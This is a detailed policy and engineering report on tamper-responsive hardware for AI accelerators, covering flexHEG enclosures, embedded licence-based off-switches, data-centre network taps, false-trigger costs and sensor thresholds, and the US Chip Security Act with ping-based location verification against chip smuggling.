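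Power and data cables also have to cross the boundary. An intruder can tap a data cable without opening the enclosure, so the device has to encrypt all outgoing data. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption takes about 75 operations per byte. An H100 exchanges 900 billion bytes per second over NVLink and can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second, so encrypting this traffic on the chip would use about 3% of its capacity. Dedicated circuits can do this more efficiently. Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack already encrypts such links, so encryption is less of an obstacle than it was when Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025.

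### Repairs and the size of the enclosure

Petrie and Aarne would prefer that nobody could open an enclosure after it was closed, but accelerators break down. They cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used 16,000 H100 GPUs and stopped 466 times in 54 days. Hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected stops, or about 330. That is roughly one hardware fault per GPU every seven years, so an enclosure holding many GPUs would have faults much more often.

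The table applies this rate to different boundaries. It uses the layout of Nvidia's NVL72 rack and Petrie and Aarne's encryption estimates for an H100 without dedicated circuits, so the numbers are only a rough guide.

| Boundary | GPUs inside | Main traffic to encrypt | Share of computing power | Average time between hardware faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip without its memory | 1 | Between chip and memory | 11% | 7 years |
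| Board | 2 | Between GPUs | 3% | 3½ years |
| Tray | 4 | Between GPUs | 3% | 22 months |
| Rack | 72 | Between racks | 0.5% | 5 weeks |
| Building | 100,000 | To the outside world | Below 0.5% | 40 minutes |

Restarting the machine is often enough to fix a fault. If one fault in ten required a repair, a sealed rack would need about four replacement GPUs over four years. The manufacturer could install spares at the start, much as solid-state drives contain extra memory to replace parts that wear out. Petrie and Aarne think this would suit the NVL72, where every GPU connects through central switches. It would be harder with Google's TPUs, which form a grid, because a failed chip leaves a gap that data has to go around.

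A small enclosure limits what an attacker gains from one successful break and what is lost when a part fails or the response triggers by mistake. But engineers would have to redesign it for each new chip, whereas a rack-sized enclosure could follow standard dimensions and be ready sooner. Its larger surface would give an attacker more places to look for a weakness, and one opening could expose 72 GPUs. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two, so that an outer enclosure keeps tools away from a protected chip.

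An enclosure around a whole server already has a commercial precedent. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* lists a product that its maker calls the first cloud-ready server certified at FIPS 140-2 level 4. Petrie and Aarne note that nobody has publicly broken it, but that little information is available about its tamper protection. The certificate doesn't show that the same approach would work around a rack of GPUs that gives off more than 86 kilowatts of heat.

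The largest proposed enclosures are whole buildings. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built facilities that protect AI models from foreign governments, partly with connections that carry data in only one direction. RAND considers these facilities possible with today's technology. Repairs are simple because authorised technicians can walk in. But RAND's design assumes that the owner wants the protection.

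### Thousands of small locks

James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes putting thousands of security blocks on each chip. Each block is a small circuit that controls an operation the chip needs, such as adding numbers or directing data along one of two paths.

Each block has a usage allowance, which is zero when the chip starts. To get an allowance, the block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip sends to the authority that issues licences. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it. The block verifies the signature and increases its allowance. Each operation then reduces the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero, the block stops working until it receives another licence.

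The random number prevents the owner from reusing an old licence. If a million chips had 10,000 blocks each, and every block used two licences a day for five years, they would use about 36 trillion numbers, and the chance that a new number matched any of them would be about one in 10²⁵. The blocks verify signatures with a public key built into their wiring, so the chip contains no secret for an attacker to extract.

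This design doesn't need a battery or intrusion sensors. A missed licence also does no lasting harm, whereas a false trigger in a destructive enclosure would ruin the accelerator.

Redundancy takes the place of the enclosure. An attacker who opens a sealed device may have to defeat only one guarantee processor. With embedded blocks, the attacker has to bypass thousands of them without damaging the useful circuits beside them. If an attacker can bypass each block with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of bypassing all *n* blocks is

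*pⁿ*

If a chip has 10,000 blocks and an attacker has a 99.9% chance of unlocking each one, the chance of unlocking the whole chip is about 1 in 22,000. At 99.99% per block, it rises to 37%. The defence is therefore very strong against an unreliable method, but it becomes much weaker as the method gets close to perfect.

The attempts would not be independent if all the blocks had the same flaw. Petrie therefore recommends putting several types of block on each chip, with different layouts and cryptographic methods. One type doesn't use cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits that the licensing authority also knows, and each licence has to contain 50 of them, which the block chooses at random. After 100 monthly licences, an observer would know at most half of the bits and would still have to guess about 25 of the next 50. At one guess per second, trying all the combinations would take about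 a year.

The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would add at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on a chip like the H100. The estimate relies on published designs for the individual circuits, and Petrie has not reported a complete chip layout or a working chip.

Designers would still have to make sure that every useful path through the chip passes through some of the blocks, and that the blocks don't slow the chip down. A design mistake could stop legitimate work on every chip of that model. Even 1,000 blocks would send out 16 kilobytes of random-looking data at each renewal, and the operator of an isolated data centre might worry that it contained stolen information. The allowance also returns to zero whenever the chip loses power, so after a power cut the whole data centre would need new licences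 before it could restart.

The off-switch also gives less precise control than flexHEG. It checks whether a chip has permission to run, but cannot detect whether the chip is training a model or answering users' questions. Petrie suggests that later versions might authorise particular models or workloads.

The main opponent Petrie considers is a secret $1 billion project to unlock at least 10,000 chips. He treats a government that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious case and lists conventional secure enclosures as a possible extra layer of protection.

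### Prototypes and independent tests

Only a few teams have publicly reported prototypes, and most of what is known about them comes from the developers. The start-up TamperSec develops enclosures for AI hardware. In a job advertisement on the online forum LessWrong, jonathan h wrote that its product prevents changes to AI chips even at the scale of nanometres. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of the product. Another team says in the PL Network directory that it has demonstrated prototypes of open computing hardware, which it describes as tamper-proof, at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere.

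Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that monitors an accelerator by measuring its power use in detail. The prototype tests a way of collecting evidence, but not the enclosure or the tamper response.

O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing protections had not been extensively tested on high-performance AI chips. Most earlier research concerned smartcards and other small, low-power devices. The research company Amodo has since assessed progress on technology for verifying AI agreements in its Verification SitRep. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo rates physical security and audits as "not on track" and adversarial testing as one of the least developed parts of the field.

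To help fill this gap, Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology, plans to add monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100 GPUs each at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The equipment will check where the servers are, how their owner uses them and which model they are running. The institute will then try to defeat the system, including by physical tampering. Lucid Computing will not see the test plan in advance, and the two sides will agree on publication rules before testing starts, so that failures become public too.

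This is a better arrangement than the one for payment terminals, whose manufacturers pay their own testers. The project has 18 months and has not yet published results. One target is to estimate the amount of computation from power use to within 10%. Lucid Computing itself warns that 16 GPUs are not a frontier cluster and that nobody knows how to extend the system to 100,000. The plan concentrates on checking claims, so even complete success would not show that a tamper response can disable a GPU in time.

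Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* offers a total of $2 million to $10 million for designs, prototypes, secure enclosures and attempts to break them. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a serious outside effort to develop flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million. They wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale use by 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

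Petrie and Aarne would start with a tamper-evident enclosure rather than a tamper response. They estimate that the enclosure would take two to ten person-years if engineers adapted existing seals, locks and cameras. They give stronger protection a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it anyway to keep their models from being stolen.

### Whether an enclosure could stop a government

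Petrie and colleagues write that flexHEG enclosures should resist "even highly-motivated nation states". The available technology doesn't meet this standard, according to Petrie and Aarne, who conclude from the public literature that the best secure enclosures are very difficult to defeat but that a nation-state can probably do it.

The enclosures could still be useful, because repeating the attack on thousands of devices might cost too much. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that governments with access to classified research may be better able to judge what is possible. Without better evidence, though, a treaty should not depend on enclosures to stop a major power that has decided to violate it. FlexHEG is better suited for use against covert adversaries, who fear being caught.

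Governments would also have to trust whoever made the guarantee processor. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of ways to check for hidden changes during chip design and manufacturing. The survey concludes that no single technique is enough against a highly capable adversary, and nobody can repair such a change after the chip leaves the factory.

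### Checking the building instead of the chip

Some researchers would leave the accelerators as they are and monitor the cables instead. MIRI has studied network taps for data centres whose owners might cheat. These devices intercept the traffic between accelerators or between accelerators and their users. Cankaya and colleagues describe how taps on the connections to the outside world could work without any processor that both sides have to trust.

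In one proposed design, all traffic into and out of the data centre passes through a gateway. The gateway calculates a hash of the data, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data, and sends only the hashes to the inspectors, while the owner keeps the data. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes, and the owner has to send the matching data to a separate, secure facility, which repeats the declared computation and checks that the output matches. If the owner used the chips for something else and sent out the results, the declared computation would not account for some of the hashes.

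The inspectors must not learn the owner's secrets, so a passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the owner a copy of everything the gateway sends to the inspectors. The owner could try to hide messages in details of the traffic, such as its timing or the numbers that label each connection, so the gateway evens out the timing and replaces those numbers with random ones. Both sides contribute to the random numbers, and each commits to its contribution before seeing the other's, so neither can control the result.

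Storing the data would be affordable. Cankaya and colleagues assume 100,000 GPUs that each produce 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, with 200 bytes of traffic per token. That is about 1.26 billion gigabytes a year, which would fit on hard drives costing around €22.5 million. They estimate that this is less than 1% of the cost of a data centre that size. They also expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, much sooner than anyone could redesign an accelerator.

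The building then has to serve as the secure enclosure. MIRI points out that the taps must intercept all or almost all communication, so inspectors would have to make sure there was no hidden cable or radio link. Taps on the outside connections make it harder to get the results of a secret computation out unnoticed, but they don't prevent the computation itself.

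## Cost and false triggers across a fleet of accelerators

Tamper-responsive hardware costs its owner money even if nobody attacks it. The enclosure makes repairs harder, and its sensors sometimes react to accidents. A bank with a few dozen security modules can tolerate this, but the operator of 100,000 accelerators might lose some to false triggers every week.

### Accidents that set off commercial devices

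IBM (2021) warns buyers of its 4769 card that "tampering or accident" can set off the sensors. The card then erases its device key and never works again. Technicians have to power the card through a USB cable while they change its batteries, and a loose cable can erase the key. IBM's *PCI-X Cryptographic Coprocessor (FC 4764; CCIN 4764)* warns that storing an older card below 1 °C can permanently disable it. A winter in an unheated warehouse might be enough. Laying the card on a metal surface can also permanently disable it, because a short circuit lowers the battery voltage.

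Payment terminals get rougher treatment. Stripe's *What happens if my Terminal card reader is tampered with?* lists shaking, dropping and liquids as causes of a permanent lock. MyTime's *Ingenico* mentions falls of more than four feet, improper cleaning and foreign objects in the card slot, and Rapyd's *General Troubleshooting for Ingenico Terminals* adds power surges and overheating. Stripe and Rapyd both tell merchants to replace the terminal. EFTPOS Central, a New Zealand supplier, writes in *What Does It Mean When an EFTPOS Terminal Has “Tampered”?* (2026) that an attempted break-in is not usually the cause. A fault in the monitoring circuit can also lock a terminal that nobody has touched.

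None of these companies says how often this happens, and there appears to be no good published rate for either HSMs or terminals. Manufacturers presumably know how many devices they replace, but to count false triggers, someone would have to examine each returned device and work out what set it off.

Heat, power failures and batteries would cause problems for accelerators in racks, though drops are unlikely. Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* gives a guaranteed battery life of at least three years. If 100,000 accelerators needed new batteries every three years, technicians would have to change about 91 a day. A mistake in one of every 1,000 changes would cause about 33 false triggers a year.

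Enclosures without batteries can fail by accident too. *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning* (Halak, Hall and colleagues, 2022) points out that accidental damage to a PUF cover disables the device just as an attack would.

### What false triggers would cost

Suppose a company owns 100,000 accelerators that cost $30,000 each, and that one in 1,000 has a false trigger each year. That is 100 false triggers a year, or about two a week. The table also uses values of $3 for an hour of an accelerator's time and $500 for a technician's visit. All of these figures are illustrative.

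| Response to a false trigger | Loss per trigger | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| A lock that someone clears within a day | $572 | $57,000 |
| A lock that someone clears after 30 days | $2,660 | $266,000 |
| Permanent disablement | $30,000 | $3 million |

Even with the permanent response, false triggers would cost only 0.1% of the fleet's $3 billion price each year. The interruptions would hardly matter either, because a fleet this size would already have about 14,000 hardware faults a year at the rate of Meta's Llama 3 training run. But losses grow in proportion to the false-trigger rate, and at one false trigger a year per 100 accelerators, the company's annual losses would reach $30 million.

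It would also be hard to tell what a trigger meant. Suppose that someone really tampers with one accelerator in 100,000 each year, and that the sensors always notice. The fleet then has one real trigger and 100 false ones, so the share of real triggers is

1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 1%

A regulator who accused the owner after every trigger would be wrong 99% of the time. If a laboratory examination found signs of tampering on 90% of attacked devices and falsely reported them on 1% of the others, a positive finding would raise the probability of a real attack from 1% to 47%. That would justify further investigation but not a penalty.

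False triggers could also hide real attempts at tampering. If the fleet averages 100 false triggers a year, chance will typically move the total up or down by about ten. An owner could ruin several accelerators while trying to open them, and the yearly total would still look normal. If the rate were one in a million, the fleet would have one false trigger every ten years, and a regulator could investigate each one thoroughly.

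### Where to set the threshold

Sensor readings fluctuate even when nothing is wrong, so the designer must choose how large a change should trigger the response. Engineers express this threshold in standard deviations, or sigmas, which measure the typical size of the fluctuations. If the noise follows a normal distribution (the bell curve), a reading has about two chances in a billion of falling more than six sigmas from the average.

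This sounds safe, but a sensor that takes a reading every millisecond takes about 31.6 billion a year. If the readings are independent, the expected number of false alarms is

1.97 × 10⁻⁹ × 3.16 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 62 per year

With one such sensor on each accelerator, the fleet would have about 6 million false alarms a year. To reduce this to 100, the designer would have to raise the limit to about 7.6 sigma.

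A higher limit makes the sensor slower to detect a faint intrusion. Suppose drilling shifts the average reading by four sigmas. With the limit at six sigmas, about one reading in 44 crosses it, so the alarm goes off after 44 milliseconds on average. With the limit at 7.6, the average delay is more than six seconds. An intruder may be able to reach the circuit that carries out the response in less time than that.

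Real noise is also less regular than a bell curve. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, looked for hidden AI computers by their effect on the electricity grid. A threshold that assumed steady noise should have caused false alarms in 0.12 of 120 hours, but it caused them in 37 to 110. The grid is very different from the inside of an enclosure, but an AI server also has fans, pumps and changing loads. In the radio-sensing experiments, a single fan caused constant false alarms.

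Manufacturers would have to measure the false-trigger rate on working servers. To be 95% confident that it was below one per 1,000 accelerators per year, they would need to run about 3,000 accelerators for a year without a single false trigger. They could do this without risking the hardware by disconnecting the tamper response and only recording when the sensors would have triggered it.

### Requiring readings or sensors to agree

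Waiting for two readings in a row beyond the limit would reduce false alarms. With independent noise and a six-sigma limit, the whole fleet would have about one false alarm every 80 years, and the response would come only a millisecond later.

A disturbance often affects many readings in a row. If a power surge lasts ten milliseconds, a sensor that waits for two readings will still raise a false alarm. The device could wait longer, but then it would miss an attack that succeeded sooner. The delay should be longer than the usual harmless disturbances and shorter than the fastest attack, which may be impossible for some sensors.

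Another option is to compare readings from several sensors. The table below covers three sensors with independent errors. Each gives a false alarm once in a million checks and detects 90% of the intrusions within its range.

| Rule | False alarms per trillion checks | Detection if all three cover the spot | Detection if only one covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any sensor can trigger the response | 3 million | 99.9% | 90% |
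| Two must agree | 3 | 97.2% | Almost none |
| All three must agree | Almost none | 72.9% | Almost none |

Requiring two sensors to agree almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses intrusions that only one sensor can detect. The designer therefore needs more sensors, so that their coverage overlaps everywhere. Petrie and Aarne's proposal to let any one sensor trigger the response avoids this problem, but it lets any faulty sensor ruin an accelerator.

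The improvement is also much smaller if the sensors share a cause of error. If one false alarm in 100 comes from something that affects all three, such as a power surge, either agreement rule will still produce about 10,000 false alarms per trillion checks. Sensors of different kinds, such as a mesh and a radio receiver, are less likely to fail together.

### Repairs inside a sealed unit

An enclosure that contains many accelerators needs opening more often. If each accelerator needs service with probability *r* in a year, the chance that a unit of *n* accelerators needs opening at least once is

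1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

The value of *r* is uncertain. Meta's training run had about 0.14 hardware faults per GPU per year, but restarting the machine may fix many of them. The table uses 0.14 as a high estimate, a tenth of that as a low estimate, and an assumed 0.05 in between.

| Accelerators that need service each year | Chance of opening a unit of 8 | Chance of opening a unit of 72 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 11% | 64% |
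| 5% | 34% | 98% |
| 14% | 70% | Almost 100% |

A sealed rack of 72 accelerators would probably need opening every year, even at the low estimate of 1.4% failing annually. The operator could instead leave failed accelerators in place. If 5% failed each year, the fleet would be 19% smaller after four years and would have lost about 10% of its capacity on average over that time. At 1.4%, the average loss would be about 3%. Permanent false triggers at one in 1,000 a year would reduce average capacity by only 0.2%, so the fleet could easily lose more capacity from a ban on repairs than from false triggers.

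Some HSM makers reduce the problem by keeping parts that will need replacing outside the protected boundary. Technicians can replace the fans and power supplies of Entrust's nShield without triggering the tamper response. On some models the fan tray also holds the backup batteries, so if the mains power is cut during the work, the new tray must be in place within an hour. By contrast, Thales' *HSM Tamper Behavior* describes a device that registers tampering when someone opens the panel in front of its fans. Thales discourages replacing a fan without good reason to suspect a fault.

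Designers could put an AI rack's power supplies and some of its pumps outside the boundary, but the accelerators and their memory have to stay inside. For a planned repair of these parts, a regulator could switch off the tamper response and send an inspector to watch. If 5% of accelerators failed each year and each failure required a separate visit, inspectors would make about 14 visits a day across the fleet. Visiting each of the 1,389 racks once a year would take only about four visits a day, but failed accelerators would then wait six months on average, which would reduce the fleet's capacity by about 2.5%.

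### What the enclosure itself would cost

The price of a hardware security module (HSM) would be a poor guide to the cost of protecting an accelerator. That price covers the processor, software and certification as well as the enclosure, and the enclosure has less heat to let out. IBM's 4769 HSM uses at most about 23 watts, roughly a fiftieth of what a Blackwell GPU can give off as heat.

Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that flexHEG would become a significant burden for buyers if it raised costs by 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, by 5% if regulations required it, or by 20% if it had high-level support. For a $30,000 accelerator, these increases would be $300 to $600, $1,500 and $6,000. The figures are useful for comparison but are not evidence of what companies would pay.

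The nearest thing to a price estimate comes from MIRI, which put the parts for its example set of defences at $35,000 to $150,000 for eight Nvidia racks, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the racks' price at $4 million each. The estimate came out of a three-week research project and assumes mass production. The equipment doesn't include a tamper response, and it is also meant to stop hidden communication, using metal enclosures, power filters and jammers.

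It also leaves out guards and inspections, which could cost more than the parts. For 100,000 accelerators in racks of 72, the parts would cost $6 million to $26 million. MIRI suggests inspectors might take racks apart, and perhaps destroy them, to look for hidden hardware. Destroying ten racks would cost $40 million.

The table puts these costs beside the others, over four years.

| Item | Share of the fleet's price or capacity |
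|---|---|
| Parts for MIRI's defences | 0.1–0.5% |
| Permanent false triggers at one in 1,000 a year, with replacement | 0.4% |
| Yearly visits to replace failed accelerators, with 5% failing a year | 2.5% |
| Destroying ten racks a year for inspection | 2.9% |
| Encrypting NVLink traffic without dedicated circuits | 3% |
| No repairs, with 1.4% failing a year | 3% |
| No repairs, with 5% failing a year | 10% |

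On these assumptions, an enclosure that inspectors could open once a year might stay below Petrie and Aarne's 5% limit, if the chips had dedicated encryption circuits and inspectors rarely destroyed racks. An enclosure that nobody could open might exceed the limit unless accelerators were very reliable. The table leaves out development costs, and the parts for a real tamper response could cost more than MIRI's.

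### Responding in stages

A device can limit the damage from false triggers by starting with a reversible response. According to Thales' *HSM Alarm Codes*, the company's Luna card sends a warning at 75 °C. At 80 °C, it stops working until it has cooled down and the operator restarts it. Above 88 °C, it erases some of its data and, if the owner has chosen this option, also erases the data it needs to decrypt users' keys. By default, the card then stays locked until the owner's security officer clears the event, according to Thales' *Tamper Events*.

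IBM's 4770 has almost the same temperature limits as Thales's device but permanently disables itself if it reaches the upper one. Thales can allow its device to recover because it trusts the security officer to clear the event. An AI company's security officer would work for the organisation that the rule is meant to restrain, so someone else would have to clear it.

Halak and colleagues built a prototype with a more flexible response. It stays mostly asleep until a motion sensor wakes it, then checks its other sensors for signs of an attack. If it finds one, it texts the owner and takes precautions that depend on the type of attack. When the device is too hot, it suspends sensitive work and moves its keys to protected memory. When someone seems to be drilling into it, opening it or freezing it, it immediately overwrites the keys in working memory. It checks again before taking its last steps,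 which include shutting down. If the danger has passed, it recovers the keys or requests new ones.

An AI chip could try reversible responses first. As soon as one sensor reported an intrusion, the chip could stop running and erase its firmware key, which a regulator could restore after an inspection. It could damage itself permanently only if a second kind of sensor agreed. This would work well against a covert adversary, who wants the chip back in service and has to explain what happened. An overt adversary would not ask for the key and would have a stopped but undamaged chip to work on, so protection against them still depends on how reliably the permanent response follows.

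Owners would also need a way to appeal. Thales' card records the type of tamper event even while switched off, and an AI chip could do the same. A regulator could compare this record with the building's temperature and power logs, then have the device examined if the records didn't match. A deadline for deciding appeals would limit the owner's losses, which at $3 an hour come to about $2,200 per accelerator for each month of delay.

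If the tamper response has already destroyed the accelerator, an appeal can only lead to compensation. At one false trigger per 1,000 accelerators a year, an insurance fund would need about $30 per accelerator annually, plus the cost of examining claims. Without these examinations, the fund would also replace accelerators that owners had ruined while trying to open them.

### Triggers set off on purpose

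A rival company, an angry employee or a hostile government may be able to make a device destroy itself just by disturbing its enclosure. For a single accelerator, the tamper response adds little danger, since anyone who can reach it could also smash it. The greater risk is an event that affects many enclosures at once, such as a cooling or power failure. If a brief failure caused 10,000 accelerators in a hall to disable themselves, the loss would be $300 million.

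Designers can reduce this risk by giving each enclosure its own sensors and backup power, and by ensuring that no network message can trigger the permanent response. They could also reserve that response for physical penetration and have the device only lock itself when it gets too hot or loses power.

The last measure could miss some attacks, because attackers can also use extreme temperatures and voltages. A compromise would be to erase the keys in those conditions but leave the hardware intact. After a cooling failure, an honest data centre owner would then lose days of work waiting for someone to restore the keys, but would keep the accelerators.

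## Laws that would rely on the hardware, and who controls the trigger

No country appears to require tamper response on AI chips. The closest attempt is the Chip Security Act, a US bill meant to stop the smuggling of exported AI chips to China. It would require companies to check where the chips are, at first with methods that need no new hardware, and would leave protection against tampering to later study.

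### What the bill requires

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives in May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a revised version to the annual defence bill.

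The June version gives the US Department of Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips that companies export or move within foreign countries. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". A destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. Chips inside the United States are exempt.

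The mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip. Commerce could choose periodic inspections, periodic statements from a US-based company that it still has all its chips, or a location check that uses signal delay. It could also accept other methods and vary the requirements by region and company. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so a cheater who knew the date could move chips beforehand.

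Commerce's rule may also require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there is evidence of tampering or attempted tampering. Companies would get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before reporting. Today's AI chips have no known tamper sensors, so evidence of tampering would have to come mainly from inspectors, staff or missed location checks.

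The requirements have weakened over time. The Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) set a 180-day deadline for location verification. The table combines this with Rehman's comparison of the first two versions and the text from June.

| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring security mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | Mandatory, within 180 days | Mandatory, within one year | Optional, within one year |
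| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Mandatory | Optional | Optional |

Tamper response could be considered in the study of stronger mechanisms. Commerce would have to examine methods of preventing tampering, how they affect performance and whether they create new vulnerabilities. It would also have to estimate the cost of defeating them at scale, which is the right measure for a rule that has to hold across thousands of chips.

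If the bill became law in December 2026, Commerce could take until December 2028 to finish the first study and until December 2030 to require anything based on it. If manufacturers waited until then to start work, the new chips would displace older ones in leading AI development between about 2034 and 2038, based on Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

Nothing in the June text directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", or to mandate location checks that need physical changes to hardware. A kill switch lets someone turn a chip off remotely, and geofencing stops it from working outside a permitted area. A tamper response that ruined the chip would clearly hinder its functionality, so the bill would not oblige Commerce to require one. But the bill does not necessarily forbid any of these measures,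 and it leaves Commerce's other export-control powers intact.

### Where the bill stands

Huizenga had already submitted a draft amendment to the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) that would have attached the Act to a defence bill. The second attempt has gone further. According to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), Politico reported on 3 December 2026 that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had signalled support for the chip bills for the first time. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott's approval was the last one needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the Act and two other chip export bills.

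As of 4 December, negotiators had not released the final text of the defence bill, so the Chip Security Act is not yet law and its details could still change. Its chances look good, though, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost the government about $12 million through 2031.

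### Checking location by signal delay

A ping-based check is the location check described earlier, in which a server times a chip's signed reply to a challenge. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so

maximum distance = 300 km × round-trip time in milliseconds / 2

If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 6 milliseconds after contacting it, the chip is at most 900 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. That rules out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 kilometres away. The true distance is smaller still, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third slower than light in a vacuum and rarely in a straight line. The chip's owner can't make a reply arrive sooner. A slow reply proves little, because the owner may have delayed it or the network may be busy.

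*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes this method as less precise than GPS but much harder to fake. GPS signals are too weak to reach chips inside data centres, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Transformer cites IAPS estimates that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year.

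The check depends on the chip's private key, because the timing alone doesn't show which chip replied. If the owner could copy the key to an ordinary computer in Malaysia, that computer could keep answering after the chip had gone to China. So could the part that holds the key, if the owner could detach it and leave it behind. The key therefore has to stay secret, and the part that holds it has to be inseparable from the circuits that do the computation.

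Nvidia's GPUs meet the second condition, since their keys are in fuses on the chip itself. It is less clear how well they meet the first, since they have no known tamper response to protect the keys. But a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have to extract a separate key from each one.

Even a perfectly protected key would not stop an overt smuggler, who could ignore the challenges. Commerce would learn that the chip was missing, but the chip would keep working. The check is more useful against a reseller who has to appear honest to keep buying chips.

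Chips that haven't been smuggled will also miss checks because of repairs and network faults. If one in 1,000 missed its check each day, a million exported chips would produce 1,000 missed checks a day. Most of those chips would respond again within days, while a smuggled chip would keep missing checks, so the time the bill allows for repairs would also help investigators tell them apart.

### Smuggling and feasibility

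Supporters argue mainly from the scale of smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is uncertain because researchers must infer it from the cases investigators have found. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told AI Frontiers in *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that US export-control officials cannot reliably tell where chips end up.

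In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), committee chairman Brian Mast cited repeated cases of Chinese espionage, theft and diversion. A week before the committee's vote, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

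Some supporters also expect the bill to help exporters. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that officials could approve more sales if they could check where the chips went.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the outlet's requests for comment.

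Other evidence supports Foster on feasibility. Transformer reports a successful demonstration of delay-based checks on Nvidia's H100. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. But the association's complaint that the mandates are untested is harder to dismiss, because a demonstration with a cooperative owner doesn't show how the system would work with a million chips, some of them held by smugglers.

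Fleet Intelligence may not settle the matter either. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed five kinds of location check, including inventory software, video and physical inspections. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, told Tavenner that only physical inspections and ping-based checks were secure, accurate, verifiable and repeatable enough. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise still expects pings mainly to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive.

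The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the tracking features could make the chips less secure. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that location reveals little without context, because a GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. The second objection is correct, but it is mainly a reason to add rules on remote access, as one of the other two chip bills does.

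### Kill switches and back doors

In 2025, Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. A back door is a hidden way to get into a device or control it. Nvidia replied publicly that its chips have no back doors or kill switches and that building them in would be a bad idea. Transformer points out that neither delay-based location checks nor the Chip Security Act requires back doors or kill switches.

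A ping-based check doesn't require a kill switch, because it only has to confirm the chip's identity. Tamper response doesn't require one either, because the device's own sensors trigger it. Petrie and colleagues would prevent software from triggering it.

Operating licences are closer to what Nvidia rejects, because refusing to renew one affects the owner much as switching off the chip would. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs and verification of that licence before a chip could connect. Unlike the Chip Security Act, such a law would give the owner a strong reason to break into the chip, so tamper response would matter much more.

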